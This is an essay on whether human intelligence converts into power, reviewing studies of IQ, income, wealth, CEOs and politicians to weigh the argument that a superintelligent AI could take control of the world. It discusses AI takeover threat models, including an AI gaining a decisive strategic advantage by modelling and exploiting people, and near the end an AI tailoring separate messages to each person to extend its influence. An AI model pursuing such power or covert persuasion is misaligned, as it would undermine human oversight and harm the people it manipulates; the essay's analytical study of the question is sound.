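# Which human competences have converted into power, and what that suggests about AI

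## Power, competence and the argument about AI

Many people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think that a sufficiently capable system could take control of the world from humans. Their reasoning usually includes the general claim that intelligence brings power to whoever has enough of it. Sceptics answer that this is not true even of people, since physicists do not run governments and the richest person alive is probably not the cleverest. Part of the dispute about AI is therefore about history and social science, where there is evidence. Economists and psychologists have compared test scores with income and rank across whole populations. Historians and biographers have traced the careers of founders, dictators, demagogues, fraudsters and conquerors, often in enough detail to show what each started with.

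### A general and an army

Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes that depend on other people, even when some of them resist. Writers on AI often use the word more broadly. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for example, treats resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals. In that sense, a hermit who gets better at fishing has gained power, and so has anyone who gets smarter in any way. The narrower definition leaves open whether getting smarter makes a person more powerful.

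A competence is a skill or disposition that a person carries with them, such as reasoning, social skill or ruthlessness. A resource is something a person holds that others respond to, such as money, office, armed followers or reputation. If a government dismisses a general, she keeps her skill at reading the ground and timing an attack, which is a competence, but loses her army, which is a resource, to her successor. Without the army she cannot take a city, however good her plan, while even an incompetent successor who commands it sometimes can.

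Competences and resources also turn into each other, which makes the historical cases hard to interpret. A good general wins battles and earns a reputation that attracts recruits. Ten years later, an observer sees a brilliant commander with a huge army and cannot easily tell how much of the conquest was due to her skill.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Psychologists usually measure intelligence by performance on tests. Alfred Binet built the first modern test in 1905 from thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and scored each child against others of the same age. Testers still score people against each other, scaling IQ scores so that the average is 100 and, in the United States, about two thirds of people fall within 15 points of it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a survey of definitions by two AI researchers, reports that people who do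 well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and that scores predict academic performance well.

An IQ is a position in a crowd of human beings, though, and that is awkward for machines. Some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the crowd would change with every advance in technology. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure. They went through the definitions that psychologists had offered, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at one of their own: intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

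Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which gives rewards that add up to at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The sum covers every such environment that a computer could in principle simulate. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it is useless in every environment except chess, where it is superb. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can work out K for every environment.

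Writers on advanced AI still start from this definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the definition's built-in preference for simple environments.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence is the ability to get what one wants, and much of what people want depends on other people, then "intelligence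 brings power" is true by definition and no evidence could count against it.

This is not entirely fair to Legg and Hutter, because their measure averages over a vast number of environments and Stalin won one enormous prize in one of them. They say explicitly that a single success proves little. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" for each one in turn, handing over the note if the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note any intelligent player has learned to say "yes", but this time the questioner, without warning, shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say "no" and live. The intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the player knows, even if it turns out badly.

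The formula also separates competence from resources, which loose talk does not. It compares two agents in the same environment, so if the environment includes an army, both agents get it. Ranking Stalin by his achievements, by contrast, credits him with the party, the police and the state as well as his own abilities.

So Patel's example doesn't count against the formal definition. It does count against the informal one that people mostly use, because in practice they judge "ability to achieve goals" by looking at who achieved them. Patel proposes using "intelligence" to mean something closer to skill with abstract concepts. The claim that intelligence brings power could then turn out false, and he suspects it is mostly false among the most powerful people. He thinks extreme power might correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height, though he offers no figures.

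One reader who replied to Patel had a different objection to the goal-based definition, that it implies the physicist Edward Witten isn't a world-class sprinter only because he never took an interest in sprinting. The definition does not strictly imply this, since an agent can have a goal and lack the ability to reach it. But the objection does show why it is hard to judge ability from achievement, since people who never tried to achieve something leave no record of whether they could have.

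Philosophers had already found a related ambiguity in the case for AI risk. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that case from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that the first is plausible for general intelligence like our own, which includes the capacity to reflect on and revise one's goals, while the second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion does not follow. Häggström (2021) agrees that their reconstruction captures how many researchers think, but defends the argument against the charge of ambiguity.

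Their distinction differs from the one between test performance and achieving goals, but it creates the same risk that an argument will switch meanings partway through. Somebody might accept that AI will far exceed human intelligence because it does so well on tests of mathematics and programming, and accept that intelligence brings power because intelligence means getting one's way. It doesn't follow that AI will gain power, because the two beliefs use different meanings of intelligence. The argument has to use a single meaning throughout, and the human record is most useful when that meaning is measured intelligence, or performance on cognitive tests relative to other people.

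### The worry and the objection, premise by premise

The argument for worry, reduced to its bones, goes like this:

1. An AI may come to far exceed every human being in intelligence.
2. Intelligence brings power.
3. So such an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition.

The second premise is often stated only briefly. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the worry that superintelligent systems might decide to end human existence, and adds that "given their superior intelligence, they will have the power to do so". *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) stipulates that artificial general intelligence is powerful enough to dominate humanity, then asks what would follow. That is a legitimate way to study the consequences, but it doesn't support the premise. A fuller version appears in *Why They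 Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers on both sides of the debate. In this version, a vastly more intelligent entity can model less intelligent beings, foresee what they will do and exploit them, so they can neither control it nor bargain with it.

This conclusion is about what an AI could do, not what it would want to do. The usual argument that an AI would want power is that power is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in this argument but thinks it may predict little about how a given agent will behave. He argues that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. So whether an AI would want power depends partly on whether it could get it.

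The objection also fits in three lines:

1. If intelligence brought power, the most intelligent humans would rule.
2. They do not.
3. So intelligence does not bring power.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a well-known version of this argument in an interview with the Financial Times. According to Business Insider's report of the interview, he said that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", and that if the smartest humans had wanted to dominate others, Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, "and they were neither". This conflates wanting power with being able to get it. Einstein may have lacked either the desire or the ability, and the fact that he didn't become powerful doesn't show which.

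The objection is logically valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise, most obviously the first. One reader answered Patel by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, intelligence matters a good deal, even though the presidency doesn't go to the highest scorer, because charisma, ambition and an appetite for risk matter too. "Intelligence brings power" can be the modest claim that more intelligence improves a person's chances, other things being equal, or the very strong claim that enough of it overcomes any disadvantage in money, allies or standing.

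The worry about AI depends on something close to the strong claim, at least for an AI that starts with few resources of its own. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) writes that the usual argument assumes a difference in intelligence will eventually win out over any differences in initial resources, and that she knows of no reason to think so. She still regards existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern and doubts only that it is overwhelmingly likely.

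Each of these claims needs different evidence. Studies of income, wealth and selection for leadership test the modest claim, and they also show how far the powerful differ from everybody else in measured intelligence. Whether the most intelligent humans would rule if intelligence mattered is partly a statistical question, because two quantities can be closely correlated without the same person ranking first in both. Testing the strong claim requires cases where someone began with little and took a great deal. The careers of conquerors, dictators and fraudsters are therefore relevant, because they show whether skill made up for missing resources or somebody else had already supplied them. The human record has no bearing on whether AI will far exceed us in intelligence. How much we can learn from it about an AI that does depends on whether people differ enough from one another to make the comparison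 informative, and on how an AI's situation differs from a person's.

### Correlation and standard deviation

Population studies report their results in two units. Both can be illustrated with an invented example in which five people take a test and each has a yearly income.

| Test score | Income ($ thousand) | Score minus average | Income minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | −20 | −10 | 200 |
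| 90 | 60 | −10 | 10 | −100 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| 110 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 120 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The average score is 100 and the average income is $50,000. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far people typically lie from the average. It is calculated by squaring each person's distance from the average, taking the mean of the squares, and then taking the square root. For the scores, the squares are 400, 100, 0, 100 and 400, with a mean of 200, so the SD is about 14 points. The SD of the incomes is about $14,000. When values follow a bell curve, as IQ scores are designed to, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. On a test with an SD of 15, an IQ of 130 is two SDs above the average, and about one person in 44 scores that high or higher.

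The correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities move together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that all the points lie on a rising straight line. The last column of the table gives the product of each person's two distances from the average. The product is positive when the person is above average on both measures or below average on both. The products sum to 300, so their mean is 60. Dividing 60 by the product of the two SDs, 200, gives r = 0.3.

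An r of 0.3 means that someone whose test score is one SD above the average has a predicted income 0.3 SDs above the average, or about $4,000 in this group. The two highest scorers earn more in total than the two lowest, but the highest scorer earns exactly the average, and the person who scored 90 earns more than the highest scorer. A correlation describes a tendency in a group, allows many exceptions, and does not show what caused what.

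### Four candidates

When someone gains power, the credit might belong to intelligence, social skill, ruthlessness or resources, and usually to some mixture.

Intelligence here means what intelligence tests measure. Social skill is the ability to read, persuade, recruit and coordinate other people. Charm and political cunning are also products of the brain, and they count as intelligence under the goal-based definition. But ordinary tests of reasoning and memory do not measure them directly, and grouping them with intelligence would obscure the distinction behind the objection about Einstein. An AI might also acquire social skill and measured intelligence at different rates. Patel observes that AI systems are currently getting smarter through training on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that this kind of improvement has much to do with power.

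Ruthlessness, the willingness to harm or betray others to get ahead, is a disposition more than an ability. A ruthless person will use options that an equally talented but scrupulous rival won't. Ruthlessness can also frighten off allies, so its net effect on a career is not obvious in advance.

Unlike the others, resources lie outside the person. Grace's list includes money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination, and Patel puts particular weight on authority that others accept. To show how much a society can supply, Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the stone age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. The intelligence of millions of other people produced most of what Bob enjoys, and his own contributed almost nothing. Bob's advantage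 is mostly over nature rather than over his neighbours, so it is not yet power in the narrow sense. Grace points out that power still varies enormously within Bob's society, depending on whether a person has a job, an audience, citizenship or the presidency.

A rough way to divide the credit for one person's success between their abilities and their office, fortune or army is to ask two questions. Would a rival of ordinary ability have done about as well with the same advantages? How far would the successful person have got without them? For a single life, the answers are guesswork. When researchers have test scores and tax records for many thousands of people, they can at least compare those who differ in one respect but are otherwise similar.

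## Intelligence, income and wealth in whole populations

Money is a resource, though not power itself, and tax offices record it carefully. Several countries have also tested the reasoning of nearly every young man they called up for military service. Researchers can match those scores to tax records to check the modest version of the claim that intelligence brings power, which is that it brings resources.

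### Test scores and later success

In 2007 the Estonian sociologist Tarmo Strenze pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis that later became part of his doctoral thesis, *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015). To test whether intelligence predicts success, he included only studies that tested people's intelligence when they were young and recorded their education, occupation or income at least three years later. This gave him 65 samples, mostly American. He excluded studies of a single firm or profession, as well as Lewis Terman's study of gifted children with IQs over 135, because a correlation weakens when the people in a sample hardly differ on one of the traits, a problem called range restriction.

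Strenze's preferred estimates for intelligence come from people who took the test before age 19 and whose success was recorded after age 29. Each is based on 26,000 to 43,000 people. The table also shows his estimates for other predictors. The index of parental status combines the parents' education, their occupations and the material comfort of the home.

| Predictor in youth | Education | Occupation | Income |
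|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Index of parental status | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Parental income | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| School grades | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

These figures include a correction for measurement error. People's test scores vary from day to day, and people misreport their pay, and both errors weaken a correlation. To correct for this, statisticians divide the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Repeated intelligence tests correlate with each other at 0.83, as do repeated reports of income, so dividing by 0.83 raises the raw correlation for income from 0.19 to about 0.23.

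A correlation of 0.23 is a real but modest advantage. If incomes follow a bell curve on a suitable scale, someone with an IQ of 130 has about a 68% chance of earning more than the median, compared with 50% for someone of average intelligence. No other predictor does much better. Among the meta-analyses of income that Strenze collected, the strongest predictor was level of education, at 0.29, while conscientiousness had a correlation of only 0.07.

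Other estimates of the link with income range from 0.15 to 0.46. The economists Samuel Bowles, Herbert Gintis and Melissa Osborne estimated 0.15 in 2001, but they averaged results from equations that already controlled for other predictors. The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, calculated 0.46 from a survey that used the US military's aptitude test. Its analyst warned that ability itself probably contributes less, since high scorers are also likely to have stayed in school longer and had more successful parents.

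In Strenze's data, the correlation with income also varies with age. It is close to zero among people in their early twenties, reaches 0.31 in the late thirties and then settles at around 0.24. One explanation is that people take time to move into jobs that match their abilities. Strenze found no clear historical trend between 1929 and 2003, although Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray had argued in *The Bell Curve* (1994) that American society was increasingly sorting people by intelligence.

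In the table, intelligence predicts income only slightly better than parental status does, which gives some support to sociologists who have long suspected that test scores are a proxy for a comfortable childhood. Strenze found 12 samples with figures for both predictors. Their correlations with income differed significantly in five, and intelligence was the stronger predictor in two of those and parental status in three. For occupation, the difference was significant in seven of 14 samples, and intelligence was the stronger predictor in all seven. Neither is just a proxy for the other, because studies that hold parental education, occupation and income constant still find an effect of intelligence, and studies that hold intelligence constant still find an effect of parents.

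A third possibility is that high scores themselves help people get into universities and jobs. American universities select students with admission tests that correlate strongly with IQ tests, and some employers test applicants. To that extent, a high score is an advantage whatever it measures, as well as a sign of competence. Strenze found only one published study that had tested this idea statistically, so nobody knows how much of the correlation this effect explains.

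Two studies followed how the advantage builds up over a career. Ganzach (2011) looked at people who had completed exactly 12 years of education. Their family background affected their wages only through their starting pay, while intelligence mainly affected how far they rose afterwards. Falch and Sandgren (2008) used tests taken at age ten and tracked people's earnings up to 65. Most of the return to ability came through the education people chose, and only a small part from a better chance of becoming a supervisor. Cleverer people therefore earned more mostly for reasons other than having power over subordinates.

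In Strenze's wider collection of meta-analyses, intelligence correlates at 0.25 with becoming a group's leader, 0.10 with popularity in a group, and 0.07 with success in negotiation. The negotiation figure is based on only 862 people.

### Wealth

Wealth is closer to power than income is, because someone with a fortune can buy a company or pay for a political campaign, which few people can do out of a salary. The link between intelligence and wealth is less certain than the link between intelligence and income.

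The standard reference is a 2007 study by Jay Zagorsky, an economist at Ohio State University. The university's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that he used data on 7,403 Americans interviewed repeatedly since 1979. Each extra IQ point was associated with roughly $200 to $600 more income a year, so people with an IQ of 130 earned on average between $6,000 and $18,500 more than those with an IQ of 100. Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a textbook figure that reproduces his data, puts the correlation between IQ and income at 0.30.

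Zagorsky found no strong relationship between IQ and wealth, meaning savings and other assets minus debts. According to Scientific American, people with an IQ of 105 had more wealth on average than people with an IQ of 110. Even among people with an IQ above 125, 6% had reached the limit on a credit card and 11% occasionally missed payments.

In Science Update's *Wealth & IQ* (2007), Zagorsky guesses that people who earn more may not end up richer because they expect the good income to continue and so feel less need to save. Inheritance and returns on capital also weaken the link between income and wealth. In an invented example, Ann earns $100,000 a year and saves 5% of it, while Ben earns $60,000 and saves 15%. If their savings grow by 5% a year, then after twenty years Ann has about $165,000 and Ben has about $298,000. Carl inherits $150,000 at the start, invests it at the same rate, saves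 none of his pay and finishes with about $398,000. Even if intelligence fully explained all three salaries, it could be no help in predicting which of them ends up richest.

Still, Zagorsky overstated his finding when he said that IQ has "really no relationship" to wealth. He compared people in similar circumstances. If those circumstances include things that intelligence affects, such as schooling, the comparison removes part of the effect he was looking for. His wealth figures were also self-reported in interviews.

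In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, however, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) matched Swedish enlistment tests to tax records for the whole population and found that ability predicts capital income much better than it predicts earnings from work. Capital income, such as interest and dividends, comes from wealth, so ability probably predicts wealth too. Sweden may differ from America here, but it is no longer safe to assume that intelligence raises pay but not wealth.

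### The dispute about top earners

A correlation averages over everybody, from cleaners to bank directors, but most people interested in power care about the top end. Studies usually ask how much able people earn. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) asked how able people are at each level of earnings.

Wash Park Prophet (2023), a blog that quotes the paper's methods, describes a sample of 59,387 Swedish-born men who took the military's compulsory test at 18 or 19, in years when at least 90% of each cohort enlisted. The military graded them from 1 to 9. The researchers looked at each man's wages over 11 years centred on age 40, so a single good year could not put anyone at the top.

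Average ability rose with pay until about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as men in the next two percentiles, according to Linköping University (2023). The top 1% of this sample is about 600 men, enough to estimate their average score to within a tenth of a standard deviation. The plateau is almost certainly not due to chance, although the small dip at the very top might be.

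Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected something like this, because they thought that family background and cumulative advantage dominate at the top. Cumulative advantage means that early success, whatever its cause, makes later success more likely. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains Denrell and Liu's mathematical model behind this idea. In the model, exceptionally able people are rare, and early luck adds little to their already excellent records. Moderately able people are common, and the lucky ones can rise far enough to fill most of the places at the top.

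The University of Amsterdam (2023) pointed out that the study covered only men, only cognitive skills and only Sweden. Finland was an obvious place to check whether the result held in another country, because its army also tests conscripts. Within weeks of the Swedish paper, the economist Marko Terviö circulated a draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), with the opposite result. He matched test scores to earnings between ages 35 and 45, as the Swedish study had. His main analysis covered men born between 1962 and 1974, and even his most restrictive sample had 336,000 of them. Their cognitive test had three parts, on visual patterns, words and arithmetic. They also answered 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence, which gave a measure of noncognitive ability.

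Terviö's curve looks almost the same as the Swedish one for the bottom 90% of earners. Average ability is flat up to about the 40th percentile of earnings and then climbs. But in the top 10%, the Finnish curve keeps climbing and gets steeper. The average man at the 80th percentile of earnings outscored about 60% of test-takers, compared with 68% at the 90th percentile and 80% in the top percentile. The curve for noncognitive ability has much the same shape.

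The contrast is sharpest for the highest test band. That band was designed to start 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and hold about 4% of men, but it held more in later cohorts because scores gradually rose. Of the men in the top percentile of Finnish earners, 29% were in this band. In Sweden, the share of men in this band was flat from the 90th to the 97th percentile of earnings, then fell steeply.

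Terviö had to work with top-coded wages. Statistical offices often withhold the exact values of the highest wages, for privacy or other reasons, and the missing detail might seem to undermine his result.

In Terviö's data, Statistics Finland had replaced every wage in each year's top percentile with the median wage of that percentile. A man who earned just enough to enter the top 1% therefore looks identical to one who earned ten times as much, and almost 90% of the yearly wages of men in the top percentile are replaced values. This should make the curve flatter near the top, because it mixes people whom true earnings would separate, so it cannot easily explain why Terviö found a steeper one. But because of the replacement, we cannot tell from his draft whether ability keeps rising within the top 1%.

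Terviö called the difference between the countries a mystery and offered some guesses. It is hard to see why the partial overlap between the cohorts, or the Swedish test having four parts and the Finnish one three, would matter only for the top tenth of earners. The division between earnings and capital income is a more plausible explanation. Business owners can often take their pay as dividends or let it build up in the firm, and they have a tax incentive to do so in Finland. If the most able high earners did this more in Sweden, they would drop out of the top wage brackets there, which would also fit the strong link that Bastani and colleagues found between ability and capital income. However, leaving entrepreneurial income out of the Finnish figures made little difference.

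Terviö also wondered whether some young Swedes who later became rich had not bothered to try on the test. The two countries also tested different groups. Swedes took the test before military service, so their scores include men who never served, while Finns took it in their first weeks as conscripts, so their scores leave those men out. But more than 85% of the top tenth of Finnish earners did serve, and the missing men would need improbably extreme scores to flatten the Finnish curve. Lastly, Terviö considered that the two economies might really reward ability differently at the top, but he could not think of a mechanism.

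Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later compared more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, and found that the curve is steepest among the top earners in both countries (abstract reproduced on the blog Marginal Revolution in Cowen 2024, *IQ matters more at the very top*). Some high scorers earn very little, but the lowest scorers are almost absent from the top. Sweden now looks like the exception, although nobody has explained why. The blogger persistentruminator suggests in *IQ & Income* that the Swedish plateau reflects men early in their careers and fades after twenty years of work, but the main Swedish result already uses wages from around the age of 40.

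The two sets of findings differ less than the papers' titles suggest. The Swedish plateau is about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top percentile of earners in Finland and Norway scores about one standard deviation above the median earner. In all three countries, the average man in the top 1% of earners has an IQ of around 115, a score that about one person in six reaches. The papers disagree about how much scores rise with income over the last few percentiles.

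### Whether more ability still helps

Exceptional ability could still help people reach the top incomes even if the plateau is real. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 men are exceptionally able, and 5% of them reach the top 1% of earners, compared with about 0.9% of the others. The exceptional men are then more than five times as likely to get there, but they fill only a tenth of the places, and the average ability at the top stays modest.

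Measuring how ability affects a person's prospects requires sorting people by score and then comparing their earnings, which Terviö also did. Average earnings rose with cognitive scores across the whole range, and rose faster near the top. Men in the top 1% of scores spent 11% of their working years between ages 35 and 45 among the top 1% of all wage earners. This was far more than their share, though they still spent nearly 90% of those years below the top 1% of earners.

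The nine-point scale puts everyone above an IQ of roughly 126 in the same band, so it can't distinguish among the very able. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, avoided this problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an exam meant for university applicants. Very able children all score near full marks on an ordinary school test, but their SAT scores are more spread out. Researchers followed children from the top 1% for decades. Those in the top quarter of this group later earned doctorates, published scientific papers and obtained patents more often than those in the bottom quarter, and were also more likely to have high incomes. These children came through talent searches, so they are not a random sample of the very able, and some of the gap may be due to the universities that admitted them. But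 the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold.

Finnish records also link test scores to invention. Terviö cites research by Aghion and colleagues in which about 7% of men with the highest score on the visual patterns test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median. Inventors and scientists can be very successful by being right about a technical problem, but a doctorate gives its holder no authority over other people.

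## Who becomes a chief executive, politician or leader

Chief executives have authority over other people, since they can hire them, dismiss them and close the plant where they work. Mayors and legislators can tax people. The Swedish army's test records, in which ability levels off among the highest earners, also include many men who later became chief executives, mayors or legislators. The army tested them at about 18, so a successful career cannot have raised their scores.

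### Chief executives

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, followed 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The researchers had each man's height, his score on the army's written reasoning test, and a psychologist's rating of his noncognitive ability. The psychologists interviewed every conscript and gave higher marks to men who showed initiative and were outgoing, persistent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility. Wanting to serve in the army earned no credit and could count against a man.

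The table compares the median chief executive of a large firm (one with at least $1.3 billion in assets) with all the men tested.

| Trait at 18 | Share of men below the median large-firm chief | Weight in the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Noncognitive ability | 92% | 58% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% | 31% |
| Height | 74% | 12% |
| All three combined | 95% | |

The weights reflect how well each trait predicted that a man would become a chief executive. Noncognitive ability counted for almost twice as much as cognitive ability, and ten extra centimetres of height counted for about as much as nine extra IQ points.

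Outscoring 83% of men corresponds to an IQ of about 114, close to the average for the top 1% of earners. Fewer than a fifth of the chief executives of large firms scored in the top 5% on the cognitive test. Doctors, lawyers and engineers scored slightly higher on that test than the chief executives, but lower on noncognitive ability.

These traits still made a big difference to a man's chances. Half of the large-firm chiefs came from the top 17% on cognitive ability, so a man in that group was about five times as likely to get such a job as a man outside it. Half came from the top 5% on the combined score, so a man in that group was about 19 times as likely to get one as a man outside it.

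But even they were unlikely to run a large firm. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive of a large firm. Some had become academics or doctors and perhaps never wanted to run a company, but about 18,000 were managers in business, including 3,610 chief executives of smaller firms. These managers outnumbered the chief executives of large firms by more than 100 to one. The paper's ratios imply about 145 large-firm chief executives in all, so roughly one in 800 of those 60,000 men ran a large firm during those seven years.

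Adams and colleagues conclude that good traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" seems too strong, at least for cognitive ability. Nearly a third of the large-firm chiefs scored in the bottom six of the army's nine bands, as did three quarters of all men. The researchers also found that the traits explain little of what the job pays. Large-firm chiefs earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still 9.7 times as much after adjusting for all three traits.

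In family firms, resources as well as ability help determine who becomes chief executive. Chiefs who had founded or inherited a family company scored about half a standard deviation lower on the cognitive test than chiefs of companies that no family controlled. Adams and colleagues suggest that families compromise on ability because they choose from so few candidates, or that relatives make up for lower ability with connections and an early education in business. Heirs also have an advantage because their parents own the shares.

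### Mayors and members of parliament

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that politics in Sweden attracts abler people. Some economic models predict the opposite, because able people give up better-paid careers to enter politics. The study used party lists for elections from 1982 to 2010, with over 200,000 candidates, and matched the men born between 1951 and 1980 to their army test scores.

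Average scores rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. On the cognitive test, mayors scored 0.68 SDs above the average man (an IQ of about 110) and members of parliament scored 0.84 SDs above (about 113). The mayors had the same average scores as chief executives of firms with 25 to 250 employees, though the mayors earned much less.

Family background explains less than half of this advantage. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their siblings and found a gap in cognitive scores 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population. The politicians' fathers were also close to a cross-section of Swedish earners, whereas the fathers of doctors and chief executives of large firms earned much more than average.

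The researchers also used conscripts' leadership scores, which summarise an army psychologist's view of each man's maturity, energy and emotional stability. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores of the occupations compared, followed by academic economists and political scientists, who had some of the lowest leadership scores. Mayors, members of parliament and chief executives had slightly lower cognitive scores than the academics but higher leadership scores. The two scores are not fully independent, because only men who reached at least the middle band of the cognitive test had a leadership interview, and the psychologist saw the test result before the interview.

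Even within politics, the most intelligent group may not be the most powerful. Swedish members of parliament score higher on intelligence than mayors, but Dal Bó and colleagues say that Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. Municipalities run the schools and care for the elderly, spend about a quarter of the country's GDP and employ a fifth of its workforce.

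Swedish parties draw up ranked lists of candidates, and taxpayers fund most of the campaigning. Candidates therefore need to impress party colleagues, who have often watched them work for years, but do not need to be rich or good on television. Dal Bó and colleagues warn against extrapolating from one country, and there is no strong reason to expect the same result where candidates must pay for their own campaigns.

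### How far a leader can outshine the group

Chief executives and politicians are clearly more intelligent than average, but not by a huge margin. One possible reason is that people stop following a leader who is too much more intelligent than they are. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton modelled this idea mathematically in 1985. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains the model and tests it.

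Suppose intelligence in a group follows a bell curve and a would-be leader is z standard deviations (SDs) above the average. If people accept guidance from anyone more intelligent than they are, the leader can influence everyone who scores lower, a share of the group written Φ(z). That share is 50% for a leader of average intelligence, 84% at one SD above average and 98% at two. In this model, more intelligence always increases a leader's influence, but each further gain adds less.

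Simonton then added two complications. People more than one SD below the leader cannot follow what the leader says, which leaves Φ(z) − Φ(z−1) as the share who are less able and can still follow. And people abler than the leader, a share 1 − Φ(z), will find fault and may become rivals. Subtracting the critics from the potential followers gives the leader's net influence:

I(z) = [Φ(z) − Φ(z−1)] − [1 − Φ(z)] = 2Φ(z) − Φ(z−1) − 1

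To find the peak, set the slope to zero. The slope of Φ at any point is the height of the bell curve there, which is proportional to e^(−z²/2). The peak is therefore where twice the height at z equals the height at z−1:

2e^(−z²/2) = e^(−(z−1)²/2)

Taking logarithms and simplifying gives z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19. In a group with an average IQ of 100, the ideal leader has an IQ of about 118.

| Leader's position (SDs above average) | Less able and can follow | Abler critics | Net influence | Net influence if everyone can follow |
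|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 50% | −16% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 31% | 7% | 38% |
| 1 | 34% | 16% | 18% | 68% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 12% | 19% | 77% |
| 2 | 14% | 2% | 11% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.1% | 2% | 99.7% |

The ideal IQ for a leader depends on the group. If the group's average IQ is 110, the best leader is 1.2 SDs above that, so a parliament should choose more intelligent leaders than a street gang. Simonton also allowed for what the group wants. The best leader is only about half an SD above the average if members care mainly about getting on with each other, but the gap is larger if they care mainly about a task.

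Several of the model's assumptions are debatable. It treats one critic as cancelling out one follower, and assumes that people who can't understand an argument won't follow the person making it. But patients take medicines whose chemistry they don't understand. The figure of 1.2 also depends on comprehension failing at a gap of exactly one SD. If it failed at a gap of d SDs, the peak would be at d/2 + (ln 2)/d, which is about 1.7 for a gap of three SDs.

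If the leader can make every message understandable, the term Φ(z−1) drops out and net influence becomes 2Φ(z) − 1 (the last column of the table), which always rises with z and so has no peak. Simonton assumed that human leaders cannot make every message understandable, because a simplified message sounds condescending to the less able and unsophisticated to everyone else. Both problems come from giving a mixed audience a single message. An AI that talks to each person separately could present the same proposal differently to a lawyer and a teenager, without either hearing the other's version.

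For an AI far above the human range, the model's prediction depends entirely on this assumption. No human critic would be more able than the AI. If people can't understand anyone one SD or more above them, the AI would also have no followers and therefore no influence. If it can explain itself to everyone, its influence would be at the maximum. So the model gives no general reason to think that very high intelligence would isolate an AI. It also doesn't show that an AI would be persuasive, because people can understand a proposal and still reject it or distrust whoever made it.

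The researchers tested the model on 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. The companies' personnel offices chose people who worked with each manager, mainly subordinates, and about 2,900 of them anonymously rated the managers' leadership. The researchers assumed that the managers' staff had an average IQ of about 106, and therefore expected the best-rated managers to have IQs of around 124. Ratings rose steeply with IQ at first, peaked at about 120 and then declined. The difference between the observed and expected peaks was within the margin of error.

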